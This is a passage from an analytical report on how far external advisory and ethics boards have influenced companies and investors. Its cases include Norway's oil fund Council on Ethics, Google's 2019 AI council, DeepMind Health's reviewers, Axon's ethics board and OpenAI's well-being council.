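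Until November 2025, the Council monitored the fund's holdings, which numbered about 7,200 companies at the end of that year, and investigated the most serious cases. It wrote to each company with questions and, if the problem was the company's conduct rather than its product, let the company comment on a draft. It could then recommend that Norges Bank place the company under observation or exclude it, which meant selling the shares and not buying them again. The bank made the decision, and the two institutions published the advice and the decision at the same time, so any override was visible.

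The Council on Ethics' *The Council's activities, 2015–2025* gives the results for eleven years:

| Council's recommendation | Norges Bank's decision | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude | Exclude | 88 |
| Observe | Observe | 16 |
| Exclude | Observe | 7 |
| Exclude or observe | Use its influence as a shareholder | 10 |

The bank therefore followed the advice exactly for 104 of these 121 companies (86%) and chose a milder measure for the other 17. The true rate may be lower, because the figures leave out any recommendations the bank did not act on. The Council on Ethics' *Observation and exclusion of companies* lists 15 companies whose cases the two institutions published in 2025, and the bank's decision matched the advice for 13 of them (87%).

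Not all of this agreement reflects influence. The guidelines require excluding companies that make tobacco, cannabis and certain weapons, and the Council writes that these exclusions follow almost automatically from political instructions. The Council also filters heavily before it recommends anything, which would raise its success rate if it puts forward only its strongest cases. In 2025 it worked on cases involving 363 companies and issued recommendations on 19.

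Even so, some of the exclusions come closer than anything else in climate or finance to showing that advice changed a decision. The fund still owned the shares when the Council recommended selling them, and it sold them afterwards. Caterpillar, the US maker of construction machinery, is the clearest example. On 2 July 2025 the Council recommended excluding it because Israeli authorities were using its bulldozers to destroy Palestinian property unlawfully. The fund's stake had been worth 24.4 billion kroner, or a little over $2 billion, at the end of 2024. The exclusion became public less than eight weeks after the recommendation.

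The size of a holding does not explain which advice the bank rejected. Earlier in 2025 it declined to exclude the mining companies Rio Tinto and South32 over environmental damage linked to a bauxite mine in the Amazon rainforest, and chose to press them as a shareholder. According to IPE, a publication for pension investors, the fund held 22.5 billion kroner of Rio Tinto shares at the end of 2024. That is slightly less than its holding in Caterpillar, which it sold. The bank also kept its much smaller stake in South32, worth 2.9 billion kroner. Under the old guidelines, the bank had to consider shareholder pressure before any exclusion, so it may have accepted the Council's findings in both cases and disagreed only about the remedy.

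Norges Bank's decisions also lagged behind the Council on Ethics' recommendations, as the bank's Supervisory Council noted in its *Report for 2024*. The decision on Rio Tinto took about six months, and the one on RLX Technology, a Chinese e-cigarette maker, took nearly seven. Advisers who do not control the timetable can lose influence to delay as well as to refusal. Some of the Council on Ethics' pending advice lost influence to delay in November 2025.

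### How Norway's parliament stopped the advice

The sale of the Caterpillar stake alarmed politicians in Washington and Oslo. Norway's finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, said the US had publicly expressed concern about it. He also said the Council had planned to look soon at technology companies including Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet because of their work for the Israeli government, according to The Irish Times' *Norway suspends $2.1tn oil fund's ethics rules* (2025). Bloomberg's *Norway Averted $230 Billion Tech Sale With Oil Fund Ethics Pause* (2025) reports that he described Caterpillar as a possible "template" for these cases. The technology holdings that might have been sold were worth up to $230 billion, about 11% of the fund and roughly a hundred times the Caterpillar stake.

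Parliament approved a change to the rules on 4 November 2025 by 85 votes to 17. Bloomberg's *Norway Lawmakers Back Raising the Bar for Oil Fund Divestments* (2025) reported that the governing Labour Party voted against its usual allies. Three days later, the Ministry of Finance issued interim guidelines that ended the Council's right to recommend exclusion or observation. The Council would still monitor the fund's investments under the interim guidelines, according to the ministry's *The Government Follows Up on the Parliament's Decision*.

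One member, the lawyer Cecilie Hellestveit, resigned in protest. Bloomberg's *Norway Big Tech Holdings Weren't at Risk, Ex-Ethics Adviser Says* (2025) reports her argument that the technology holdings had never been at risk and that the politicians' decision "had no root in reality". The Council's criteria partly support her. In cases about war, it gives weight to whether a company supplies products specially adapted for use in the conflict, and much of what large technology companies sell is general-purpose. Norges Bank could also have refused the advice, as it did with Rio Tinto. But bulldozers are also general-purpose, and the Council had still recommended excluding Caterpillar. The rules changed before the Council reached a conclusion about Microsoft, so nobody can know what it would have been.

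The politicians stopped the advice even though the bank had the power to reject it. One likely reason is that the Council's recommendations were published. If the Council had recommended selling Microsoft, Norges Bank would have had to choose between a very expensive sale and publicly refusing to act on a finding about war crimes. Ending the recommendations removed that choice. The government also gave a broader reason, that the guidelines dated from a more peaceful time and needed a review. Both motives may have been real, but the timing fits the first one better.

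The episode supports the theory that a board loses influence when the institution has more to lose by following its advice. It also shows that advisers with a good record of influence can still lose it. The bank's decision to follow the advice on Caterpillar made a similar recommendation on technology companies look dangerous, and Hellestveit's public exit did not reverse the change.

The Council continues in a weaker role. It applies the same threshold, but now sends Norges Bank a risk assessment instead of a recommendation, and the bank decides what to do. The Council sent one assessment in the last weeks of 2025. It doesn't publish these assessments, so outsiders can no longer calculate how often the bank follows its warnings. Recommendations still awaiting a decision on 7 November now have the same status as the assessments. Of the 19 companies on which the Council issued recommendations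 in 2025, 11 had no published decision, including ten that it wanted to exclude.

The Council had already lost part of its remit before the suspension. Norway's 2016 rule on coal companies allowed Norges Bank to exclude them without the Council's advice, and the bank had excluded 65 this way by the end of 2025. In 2022 the bank gained the same right over companies with unacceptable greenhouse gas emissions, and the Council has not dealt with the subject since. The coal rule has produced more exclusions than any other, so these changes don't look like a defeat for the climate cause. The bank could do this work itself and no longer needed the Council's advice on it.

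A government-appointed committee delivered its proposals for permanent rules on 15 October 2026. The Council would stay professionally independent and keep assessing ethical risks but would no longer recommend how to respond, according to NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026), an article from the business school where one committee member teaches. Norges Bank would normally try to influence a company first and exclude it only if that failed. The public would still learn which companies the fund had excluded and why. It is less clear whether the public would learn of a warning that led only to private talks with a company.

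The committee's proposal to allow investment in some makers of nuclear weapons got most of the attention and drew sharp criticism from several parties, including the Greens and the Socialist Left, whose votes the Labour government needs to pass its budget. *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (Norway's News in English, 2026) reported that the government would hold a consultation before making its own proposal. The interim rules remain in force until parliament decides.

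### Survival without a public record

Deutsche Bank's second board of famous outsiders shows that such bodies can last for years. The bank's management created a Global Advisory Board with six founding members, who first met in New York on 1 November 2022. Deutsche Bank (2022) said the board would advise management on economic, geopolitical and technological developments that affect the bank. The bank's web page, *Global Advisory Board*, lists as members former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, former PepsiCo head Indra Nooyi, former MIT president Rafael Reif and the diplomat Richard Haass. The chairman, Paul Achleitner, previously led the bank's own supervisory board. The bank still listed the group in August 2026, nearly four years after its first meeting.

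No advice from this board is public, and its pay and later meetings are unclear. Its task closely resembles that of Enron's panel, which also briefed executives on world events. Such a board may survive partly because it rarely has to tell the bank to give anything up. A private warning about a trade war, for example, could still change a large decision. The board's survival is evidence that the bank likes having it, but very little evidence of what the bank does differently as a result.

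The main net-zero alliances in banking and insurance have collapsed, and critics sometimes count them among failed climate groups. Their members had promised to bring the emissions linked to their lending, investments or insurance down to net zero. These members were the companies themselves, so a bank that left was breaking or withdrawing a promise to its peers, often while those peers were leaving too, rather than rejecting an independent adviser's opinion. The collapse shows that companies abandon voluntary pledges when keeping them becomes politically or legally riskier. It would be evidence about advisers only if records showed that a bank's own advisory board had told it to stay and the bank had left anyway.

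### How the six bodies ended

Of the six bodies, only Deutsche Bank's climate board clearly stalled. By a stricter standard, Norway's Council on Ethics could also count because it has lost its main power, though it still meets and investigates companies. There is no record of Enron's panel or Lehman's council ending separately from its company's bankruptcy, so we can't tell whether either would have faded anyway.

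| Body | Founded | Last public trace | End state | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron's advisory panel | By early 1999 | 1999, when Krugman resigned | End date unclear; company bankrupt in 2001 | Agenda control: Enron's own business was not discussed |
| Lehman Brothers' Council on Climate Change | By February 2007 | Summit of December 2007 | End date unclear; company bankrupt in 2008 | None shown; the host failed |
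| Deutsche Bank's Climate Change Advisory Board | 2008 | November 2010 | Inactive; no announced end found | Unknown |
| Drax's Independent Advisory Board | 2019 | Update of early 2026 | Active | Possibly agenda control and the cost of the advice |
| Norway's Council on Ethics | 2004 | Review of October 2026 | Active, without the right to recommend exclusion | Following the advice became too expensive |
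| Deutsche Bank's Global Advisory Board | 2022 | Listing of August 2026 | Active | None visible, because the advice is private |

Six cases are too few to show how often boards stall, and these six probably overrepresent active boards. Boards that publish letters or half-year updates are easy to study, but a board that stopped meeting after two sessions may have left no record. The cases do show that a board's survival is a poor measure of its influence. Norway's Council has the strongest record of changing what an investor did, yet it is the only one of the six whose powers a government cut back.

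## Case histories from Google, DeepMind and Axon

Google, DeepMind and Axon were among the first AI companies to set up external advisory boards. None of them had to publish its response to every recommendation, which Norges Bank had to do until 2025. Anyone studying the boards has to infer their influence from annual reports, resignation statements and news coverage.

### Google's council of 2019

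On 26 March 2019 Google announced an eight-member Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. Kent Walker, the company's head of global affairs, wrote in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019) that the council would consider hard questions under Google's AI Principles, such as face recognition and fairness in machine learning. According to Time, Google had adopted these principles in 2018 after a staff revolt forced it to retreat from a military contract. The council would meet four times in 2019, starting in April, and Google planned to publish a summary of the discussions. Walker also said Google wanted to see what agenda the members would set (The Japan Times, 2019).

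Five of the members were academics, including the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, the AI researcher Joanna Bryson and the philosopher Luciano Floridi. The others were William Burns, a former US deputy secretary of state; Kay Coles James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank; and Dyan Gibbens, the chief executive of a drone company.

Staff objected to two of these choices. The choice of Gibbens revived the argument over military uses of Google's AI. A group called Googlers Against Transphobia started a petition to remove James, whom it described as "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant", according to Common Dreams (2019). MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google's AI ethics council* (2019) reported that almost a thousand people had signed by 1 April, including academics and others from outside the company.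 ITPro's *Google scraps embattled AI ethics board after a week* later put the total above 2,300. Reports differ on how many signatories worked for Google.

Acquisti resigned on 30 March, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Google pulls plug on AI, tech advisory board*. Other members also came under pressure to leave. Google ended the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it. In a note added to his original post, Walker wrote that the council could not work as intended "in the current environment" and that Google would find other ways of getting outside opinions, but he did not name a successor to the council.

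The council had given no advice, so none of the five grades applies to it, and we can't tell whether Google would have listened. But its failure shows that a company's own staff can have far more power over it than its advisers do. Google clearly wanted this council, and employees helped to end it in little more than a week.

The episode also complicates the idea that famous advisers lend a company their good name. The petitioners complained that Google was lending its name to James by treating her views as worthy of a place in its decisions. Letterie and Swank's model has one audience to persuade, but Google had several. It may have picked James partly to reassure conservatives in Washington, though this is only a guess. If so, the choice that pleased them angered employees whose work the company needed every day.

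### DeepMind's secret ethics board

When Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in January 2014, the deal included a promise of an ethics board. DeepMind then refused to name the members or describe what they discussed. In January 2016, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis told reporters that the company had convened the board and that it was progressing well.

A *Book review* on the forum LessWrong quotes Mallaby (2026), whose book about Hassabis and DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*, describes a gathering at SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. The reviewer identifies it as a meeting of DeepMind's safety board, presumably the same body. Musk and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, were there and heard about DeepMind's plans. OpenAI's founding then angered Hassabis because, according to Mallaby, Musk and Hoffman had used what they heard to double-cross him.

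This is Hassabis's account, and Musk and Hoffman may remember it differently. But it suggests that in a young industry, some of the outsiders who understand the technology best are rich enough to start a competitor. Enron and Deutsche Bank never had this problem with their advisers. A company that fears it has a legitimate reason to tell its advisers less, and advisers who know less are easier to ignore. No advice from DeepMind's ethics board appears to be public, so the board's grade is "no public trace".

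### The reviewers of DeepMind Health

DeepMind's health unit took nearly the opposite approach to outside scrutiny. It launched in February 2016 with an Independent Review Panel, whose nine members elected a former member of parliament, Julian Huppert, as chair. DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman chose the reviewers himself, although he had not worked with any of them. He wrote in the panel's first report (2017) that the company needed people who would "yell at us".

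The reviewers signed no secrecy agreement and could speak freely to the press. They set their own agenda, ran their own secretariat and hired experts without asking DeepMind's permission. Their only duty was to publish an annual report. DeepMind gave them £50,000 a year and agreed to more funding when they spent £59,315. The reviewers took no pay at first, to show their independence, but found that this made it hard for some members to give enough time. In comments published by the Science Media Centre, Hetan Shah, who ran the Royal Statistical Society, urged other companies handling sensitive data to follow DeepMind's example.

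The reviewers soon had to examine a scandal. In late 2015 the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, had given DeepMind identifiable records of 1.6 million patients to test Streams, an app that warns staff about acute kidney injury. The reviewers hired a lawyer, who concluded that DeepMind had only processed the data on the hospital's behalf, so any breach of data protection law was the hospital's responsibility. That same week, in July 2017, the UK's Information Commissioner ruled that the hospital had broken that law.

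Critics thought the panel was too soft. The privacy group medConfidential likened its report to a child offering his mother as an alibi. Quartz reported that the reviewers did not seem entirely sure how DeepMind used AI on health data, despite their special access. However, the Commissioner agreed with the panel's lawyer about DeepMind's legal role, so the charge of softness is weak on that question.

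DeepMind responded to the report in DeepMind Health's *Independent Reviewers* (2017), and the reviewers checked its progress a year later. This is unusually good evidence because the advice came first and both the advisers and the company followed up on it. The table lists four of the 2017 recommendations and the results that the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) described.

| Recommendation of July 2017 | DeepMind Health's response by June 2018 | Grade |
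|---|---|---|
| Publish all future contracts with the public sector | Published new contracts with hospitals in Taunton and Yeovil, having already published those with the Royal Free | Matching outcome |
| Fix the security flaws that the panel's auditors found | Limited repeated login requests and planned further fixes | Details only |
| Draw up a strategy for engaging the public | Held workshops and a day-long summit, but had no cohesive plan for the next steps | Matching outcome |
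| Find a better way to handle large numbers of alerts | Began matching alerts to the roles of staff | Details only |

The reviewers saw the most radical change in DeepMind's public engagement. This counts only as a matching outcome, because DeepMind was also under pressure from the press and the regulator. DeepMind admitted in its response to the Commissioner's ruling that it had built tools for clinicians without thinking enough about patients and the public, and it might have reached that view without a panel.

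In their 2018 report, the reviewers asked whether Alphabet, the parent company of Google and DeepMind, could one day order DeepMind Health to break its promises, and how much a new chief executive could undo. DeepMind Health had promised on its website that patient data would never be connected to Google accounts or services, yet its breast-screening project was going to use Google's cloud. The reviewers accepted that the cloud was secure but wanted to know exactly what the promise meant. They encouraged DeepMind Health to entrench its separation from Alphabet and recommended that it look for ways to make its public commitments survive a change of leadership or a decision by its owners.

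That June, Dominic King (2018) replied for the company in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*. He pointed to its binding contracts with hospitals but offered nothing that would restrain Alphabet. On 13 November, Hassabis, Suleyman and King (2018) announced in *Scaling Streams with Google* that the Streams team would join Google. They promised that hospitals would keep control of their data but did not mention the panel. Research Professional News reported that the move ended the panel. According to Medical Device Network, Google announced no plans to set up a similar one or to publish its hospital contracts as DeepMind had done.

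The transfer counts as an override because the reviewers had asked for more distance from Alphabet, and five months later the unit moved into Alphabet's largest company. The reviewers don't seem to have advised on the transfer itself. Huppert, who had by then stepped down as chair, said he was confident that Google would handle the data judiciously. Julia Powles, a legal researcher at New York University and a critic of the project, replied that DeepMind's promise had been worthless without a contract behind it. BIIA's *UK AI group that processes 1.6m NHS patient data* includes both comments.

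The reviewers' warning was public for five months before the announcement, so secrecy can't explain this result. The panel was free to publish, which should make advice hard to ignore, and DeepMind did respond on contracts, security and engagement. But the panel belonged to one unit of a much larger company, and its mandate ended when that unit moved. DeepMind does not seem to have been planning to close the panel earlier in the year, when it agreed to pay each reviewer £6,157 annually and three new members joined. The panel was dissolved with its work unfinished, since its members had meant to check DeepMind Health against a list of 12 principles every year.

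### Axon and face recognition

Axon's board lasted four years and left the fullest record of the three companies' boards. When it launched in April 2018, Segarra (2018) reported in *Police Body Cameras Could Get Facial Recognition Technology* that Axon was weighing the benefits of adding face recognition to its cameras. Civil-rights and technology groups were already pressing the company not to add it. In a letter to the board, published by the digital-rights group EFF (2018), they called real-time face recognition on body cameras categorically unethical.

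In June 2019, the board advised against face matching, but not against every use of the technology. Government Technology's *Axon Decides Against Facial Recognition for Body Cameras* explains that the members distinguished matching from detecting a face in an image and tracking it through a video. They found face recognition too unreliable to justify its use on body cameras and were particularly worried about unequal accuracy across races and genders.

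Axon agreed, but its chief executive, Rick Smith, said only that the company would not sell face matching on its body cameras "at this time", citing technical limits as well as ethical concerns, according to Complex. The board had not asked for a permanent ban either. Its members planned to revisit whether face recognition on body cameras could ever be ethical, according to *Leading producer of police body cameras agrees to keep face recognition off* by the Policing Project, the group at New York University's law school that provided the board's staff.

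Segarra's report shows that Axon was interested in the technology a year before its pledge, but not that it had planned a product. The pledge matched the board's advice, but the outside campaign and the technical limits could also explain it.

A less famous case is better evidence of influence. In their 2022 statement for the Policing Project, the members who resigned said the board had persuaded Axon to withdraw a new software tool that collected data from social media sites. Axon had evidently wanted to offer the tool, so the board changed a decision if the members' account is accurate. They also credited the board with Axon's support for laws on licence-plate readers and its creation of a coalition of community leaders to comment on products, neither of which required Axon to give up a product. The members added that Axon had sometimes rejected their advice, but gave no examples.

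### The Taser drone

In 2021 Axon told the board about Project ION, a plan for a Taser that police could mount on a drone or robot, according to the Policing Project (2023). The members studied it for more than a year and developed a possible pilot, The Record reported. Police would have used the drone only where it might save an officer from having to fire a gun.

In May 2022 the board voted eight to four against the pilot. Even with the safeguards Axon had offered, the majority feared that the drone would lead police to use force more often and that Black people and other minorities would suffer most, according to the Policing Project's *Project ION Key Takeaways*. A research review commissioned by the board found mixed evidence on whether Tasers increase the use of force. The members knew Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also set out the controls a responsible pilot would need and began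 a public report.

Later that month a gunman attacked an elementary school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Smith announced that Axon would develop Taser drones to station in schools and other public places, where AI surveillance would activate them. The board had never considered this use. The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) reports that Barry Friedman, a law professor and the board's former chair, said he had begged Smith not to go public without consulting the members, as the board's operating principles required.

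Nine of the 12 members resigned on 6 June. All 12 had voted, so at least one of the nine must have voted for the pilot, and the dispute was therefore about more than the rejected recommendation. In their statement, the nine objected to the surveillance and to Axon breaking its commitment to consult them, and they accused the company of exploiting the shootings.

Axon announced the same day that it was pausing the project. Smith said he had meant to start a conversation, according to Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*. He also told Police Magazine that the school drone was "an idea, not a product".

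The announcement was an override, because the board had just rejected a much narrower version of the same weapon and urged Axon not to rush. It was also agenda control, because Axon kept the school plan from the members until it was too late for them to advise on the design. The resignations probably contributed to the pause, since Axon acted on the day they became public. But the proposal had also caused a wider outcry, so the pause counts only as a matching outcome.

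The members resigned publicly, and this was followed by a result that a year of study and a clear vote had not produced. But they could resign only once, and afterwards most of the people who knew Axon's plans best no longer had access to them. Ryan Calo, one of the nine who resigned, later told The Markup that ethics needs the law as a backstop.

### Did the influence last?

Axon replaced the board in September 2022 with an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council of academics and community leaders. Axon calls the council independent, but one of the company's executive vice presidents leads it. The council advises on "a limited number of products per year". A year later, The Markup found no public reports from the council and no public copy of its operating principles. The old board's reports had also disappeared from Axon's website. Axon declined to make council members available for interviews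 and did not directly answer when asked whether they were advising on the drone.

In January 2023 the former members published the report they had begun before they resigned. They recommended that Taser drones be used only with local lawmakers' approval and that a human make every decision to use force. Axon's pause on the drone was short. By April the company was again describing robots with "less-lethal" weapons as a long-term opportunity, and in July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots, some of which can make a noise as loud as a semi-automatic rifle to distract people.

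The Jubitz Family Foundation, an Axon shareholder, proposed that the company stop developing the weapon, but Axon opposed the proposal. Axon estimated that a drone could have replaced lethal force in 57% of the fatal police shootings in its analysis, but did not give The Markup details of how it reached the figure. In September 2023 Axon said the concept was still at an early stage, with nothing for sale, and that interest was highest where it could save the lives of officers and the public. That sounds closer to the pilot the board had voted down than to the plan for schools. The board members may have helped to end or at least delay the school plan, but they did not persuade Axon to give up the weapon.

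The pledge on face recognition lasted longer. On 3 December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began a trial of Axon body cameras that match faces, with up to 50 officers. Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025) described it as the world's first police test of these cameras. The software looked for 6,341 people on one watch list and another 724 with serious criminal warrants, according to Police1. Officers did not learn of matches while on patrol, and staff checked the results for accuracy at the station.

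Smith called the trial early-stage field research, not a product launch. In an Associated Press story carried by the Daily Herald, Friedman objected that Axon was moving ahead without enough public debate, testing and expert vetting. Friedman has a point, because the board had asked Axon not to develop face matching, and a field trial is a normal part of developing a product. But Smith does too, because the board based its advice on how unreliable the technology was in 2019, and a trial that hides matches from officers is a fairly cautious way to find out whether it has improved.

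The trial would count as an override of the old advice unless Axon began it with good evidence that accuracy had improved and had become more equal across races and genders. It is unclear whether the successor council examined this question, or what Axon decided after the trial.

Axon kept its pledge for almost six and a half years, and for more than half of that time the board that had asked for it no longer existed. Axon may have kept the pledge in those later years because the technology was still too poor to sell, or because breaking a public promise would have been embarrassing. If embarrassment was the reason, the board still had influence after it was gone. However, the pledge applied only "at this time", and once the members had resigned, Axon could decide for itself when to end it.

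## Case histories from OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI formed two groups of outside advisers in 2025, one on its users' well-being and one on its nonprofit. Anthropic has a council on national security and another on economics. Outsiders know about the well-being group's advice mostly from OpenAI's announcements and a leak to the Wall Street Journal, so the group's influence is harder to judge than that of Axon's board.

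### OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI

In early 2025 OpenAI began consulting experts on youth development, mental health and how people interact with computers. On 2 September, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) described these experts as a council and set out 120 days of work on protecting teenagers and users in distress. The council would advise on products, research and policy. Its members met OpenAI's staff in person in early October, and the company announced their names on 14 October.

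The launch notice listed eight members. The version on OpenAI's website in June 2026 listed six: David Bickham of Boston Children's Hospital; Mathilde Cerioli of everyone.AI, a nonprofit concerned with children and AI; Munmun De Choudhury of Georgia Tech; Tracy Dennis-Tiwary of Hunter College; David Mohr of Northwestern University; and Robert Ross, who began as a paediatrician and later ran the California Endowment, a health foundation.

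Some members helped with parental controls before the council formally existed. OpenAI asked them which controls to build first and how to tell parents that a teenager might be in distress, and it credits them with the caring tone of the alerts. The wording counts as "details only". The order of the controls could matter more, but OpenAI doesn't say what it would have built first without the advice. OpenAI also consults a Global Physician Network of more than 250 doctors on similar questions, which makes it hard to trace any change to the council alone.

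### The plan for erotica

A few hours after OpenAI introduced the council, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults. The post surprised OpenAI's staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises the Wall Street Journal's reporting. Altman answered critics of the plan by saying that OpenAI was not the world's "moral police" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*). It is unclear whether anyone mentioned the plan to the council when it met the week before.

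In January 2026 OpenAI briefed the council on the "adult mode", and the members unanimously opposed it. They argued that erotica from a chatbot could make people emotionally dependent on it and that minors would find ways around any protections. One member, citing users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI told the council it would go ahead anyway.

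If the Journal's account is accurate, OpenAI overrode the council. In the replies reported in Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, OpenAI defended its age checks and described the feature as smut rather than pornography, but did not dispute that the council had objected.

The consultation also came late. OpenAI first planned to launch the feature in December 2025, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). On that schedule, the January briefing would have followed the launch. Members may have raised the subject earlier, but by January Altman had been publicly committed to the plan for three months and could no longer drop it quietly.

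In early March OpenAI postponed the launch without setting a new date. It said it wanted to concentrate on work that mattered to more users, that internal concerns and technical problems had also contributed to the delay, and that adult mode was still coming. The Journal's story about the January meeting appeared around mid-March. On 25 March the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the feature indefinitely. The company told the newspaper it wanted long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before making any decision about a product.

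### Why OpenAI shelved it

OpenAI eventually did roughly what the council wanted, but it had several other reasons. Some investors asked why it would risk its reputation for a product with a "relatively small upside", and The Next Web suggests this objection may have been decisive. Altman had earlier suggested that erotica would increase growth and revenue, so the investors seem to have disagreed with him about the potential gain as well as the risk.

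Employees objected too. Some doubted that the feature fitted OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity, and a former senior employee told the Financial Times that the issue was one reason they left, according to Business Today (2026). Staff had also warned internally about compulsive use, a drift towards more extreme content and the loss of real relationships. These worries overlap heavily with the council's, so even if concern about emotional dependence stopped the project, it could have come from OpenAI's own employees.

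The age check was a serious obstacle. The Journal reported that the system at one point mistook about 12% of minors for adults. About 100 million minors used ChatGPT each week, so that error rate could have let through about 12 million of them, and even a 1% error rate would have let through a million. OpenAI replied that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system could be foolproof. A better age check would not have addressed emotional dependence among adults.

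OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content. When engineers used data that included such content, the models also produced illegal scenarios, such as incest, that were hard to filter out. This problem would have delayed the feature's launch whatever the advisers thought.

OpenAI was also cutting back on products outside its main business. In the same week, it announced the end of Sora, its video generator, and lost a planned $1 billion investment from Disney as a result. Business Today reports that the company wanted to focus on coding assistants and a "super app" for work, and was preparing for a possible stock-market listing as early as the end of the year. Since OpenAI was willing to give up Sora for commercial reasons, it probably didn't need its advisers to persuade it to drop a riskier product with a small upside.

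OpenAI postponed the launch of adult mode before the Journal's story appeared, so publicity about the council's opposition did not cause that delay. In early March OpenAI still said adult mode was coming, but by the end of the month it had no timetable and had added a new condition, long-term research. The leak may have contributed to this change. It made the council's dissent public without anyone having to resign, and the "suicide coach" phrase was soon in headlines.

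The warning may also have made it legally riskier to launch adult mode. OpenAI faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, and that week it listed the lawsuits among the main risks to its business in a document for investors. If it had launched adult mode and a user had died, lawyers could have shown that the company's own experts had predicted the harm. No published account shows that OpenAI's executives weighed this risk.

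Most accounts of the decision give the council little credit. *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026), an AFP article in The Star, cites a Financial Times report of objections from staff and investors and does not mention the advisers. Business Today does not mention them either. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* mentions the advisers' earlier opposition but does not report that they played a part in the final decision.

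The best evidence that the council influenced OpenAI is the company's stated reason for waiting, which was the need for research on emotional attachment. That research would address the council's concern about dependence much more directly than the investors' concern about profit. If the age check had been the only problem, OpenAI could have promised to wait for a better one. But a company that drops a product for commercial reasons may prefer to give a reason that sounds responsible.

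The shelving therefore counts as a matching outcome. The council clearly failed to persuade OpenAI in January. By March its warning was probably one more objection to a project that had already lost much of its support. The case fits the theory that advisers matter most when a company is close to indifferent, but OpenAI might well have made the same decision without a council. Emails or minutes from February and March could show which objection its executives took most seriously, and the lawsuits may eventually make some of these public.

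### The council's work since the dispute

In September 2026, adult mode still had no launch date and ChatGPT still restricted erotic content, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). The decision has therefore lasted longer than Axon's pause on its Taser drone, although OpenAI has not promised to make it permanent.

The council also had a part in a less contentious product, "trusted contact", which lets adults name someone for ChatGPT to notify if the user may be in danger. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published in February, said the company was working on the feature with council members and doctors. At launch, OpenAI credited the council, the physicians' network and the American Psychological Association, and quoted De Choudhury praising the feature. The quotation shows that at least one member was willing to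 endorse OpenAI's work publicly, but it is unclear what the council recommended, so the grade is "no public trace".

In August the company released a separate version of ChatGPT for teenagers. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), anyone its system judges to be under 18 is automatically moved to this version. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, last updated in October, describes tests with more than 4,000 prompts before and after the release. ChatGPT reliably refused explicit sexual roleplay. But parents' accounts received no alerts when testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new linked teen accounts. The institute, which is part of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, rated the product an unacceptable risk for everyone under 18.

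These results make the council's best-documented contribution look smaller. Its members had helped OpenAI word its alerts considerately, but that does not help parents who never receive them. A company can reword an alert quickly, whereas detecting crises reliably takes far more work and risks false alarms. The advisers may have pressed OpenAI on detection too, so the failure is better evidence of which advice is easy to follow than of how good their advice was.

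### OpenAI's nonprofit commission

Robert Ross had advised OpenAI once before, on a commission about the future of its nonprofit. The company appointed him on 15 April 2025 with three other advisers: Dolores Huerta, co-founder of the United Farm Workers union; Monica Lozano, former publisher of the Spanish-language newspaper La Opinión; and Jack Oliver, a lawyer and investor who had co-chaired the ONE Campaign against poverty (OpenAI, 2025). Daniel Zingale, a former adviser to California governors of both parties, convened the group. It had 90 days to give OpenAI's board its findings on how the nonprofit should spend what might become a very large sum.

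At the time, OpenAI planned to end the nonprofit's control over its business. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI taps high-profile advisors for its nonprofit*, argued that the commission might be only partly about philanthropy. OpenAI needed the approval of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who oversees the state's charities. A week earlier, a group of nonprofits and labour organisations had petitioned him to stop the plan. Twelve former employees had also asked to support part of Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's nonprofit mission. The company had to restructure by the end of the year to receive all of a $40 billion investment led by SoftBank.

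The choice of members fits Letterie and Swank's model, with Bonta as the sceptical parliament. He could block the restructuring, and well-known figures from California's unions and charities were a sensible choice to reassure him. This also gave the commission potential leverage, because Huerta could have made Bonta's approval harder to get by publicly attacking the restructuring. But OpenAI had asked the members how the nonprofit should give money away, not whether it should keep control of the company.

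The commission seems to have worked hard and with considerable freedom. Its report of 16 July describes three months of conversations with more than 500 people and 100 organisations (The Commission to Advise OpenAI's Nonprofit, 2025). The members said they had initiated all these meetings themselves and that OpenAI had given them "unfettered access" to its most senior researchers. Some of the communities they consulted were sceptical of the exercise, and many participants complained that organisations too often consult people after making their decisions.

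Most of the report is about philanthropy. The members wanted OpenAI's nonprofit to reduce economic inequality, help people understand AI and give communities more say over grants. On governance, they asked for a nonprofit board whose first loyalty was to the public mission, strict conflict-of-interest rules and a fair valuation of any assets transferred to the nonprofit. They also wanted the for-profit business to guarantee funding for the nonprofit without interfering in it. They called oversight by the attorneys general of California and Delaware a strength that OpenAI should keep.

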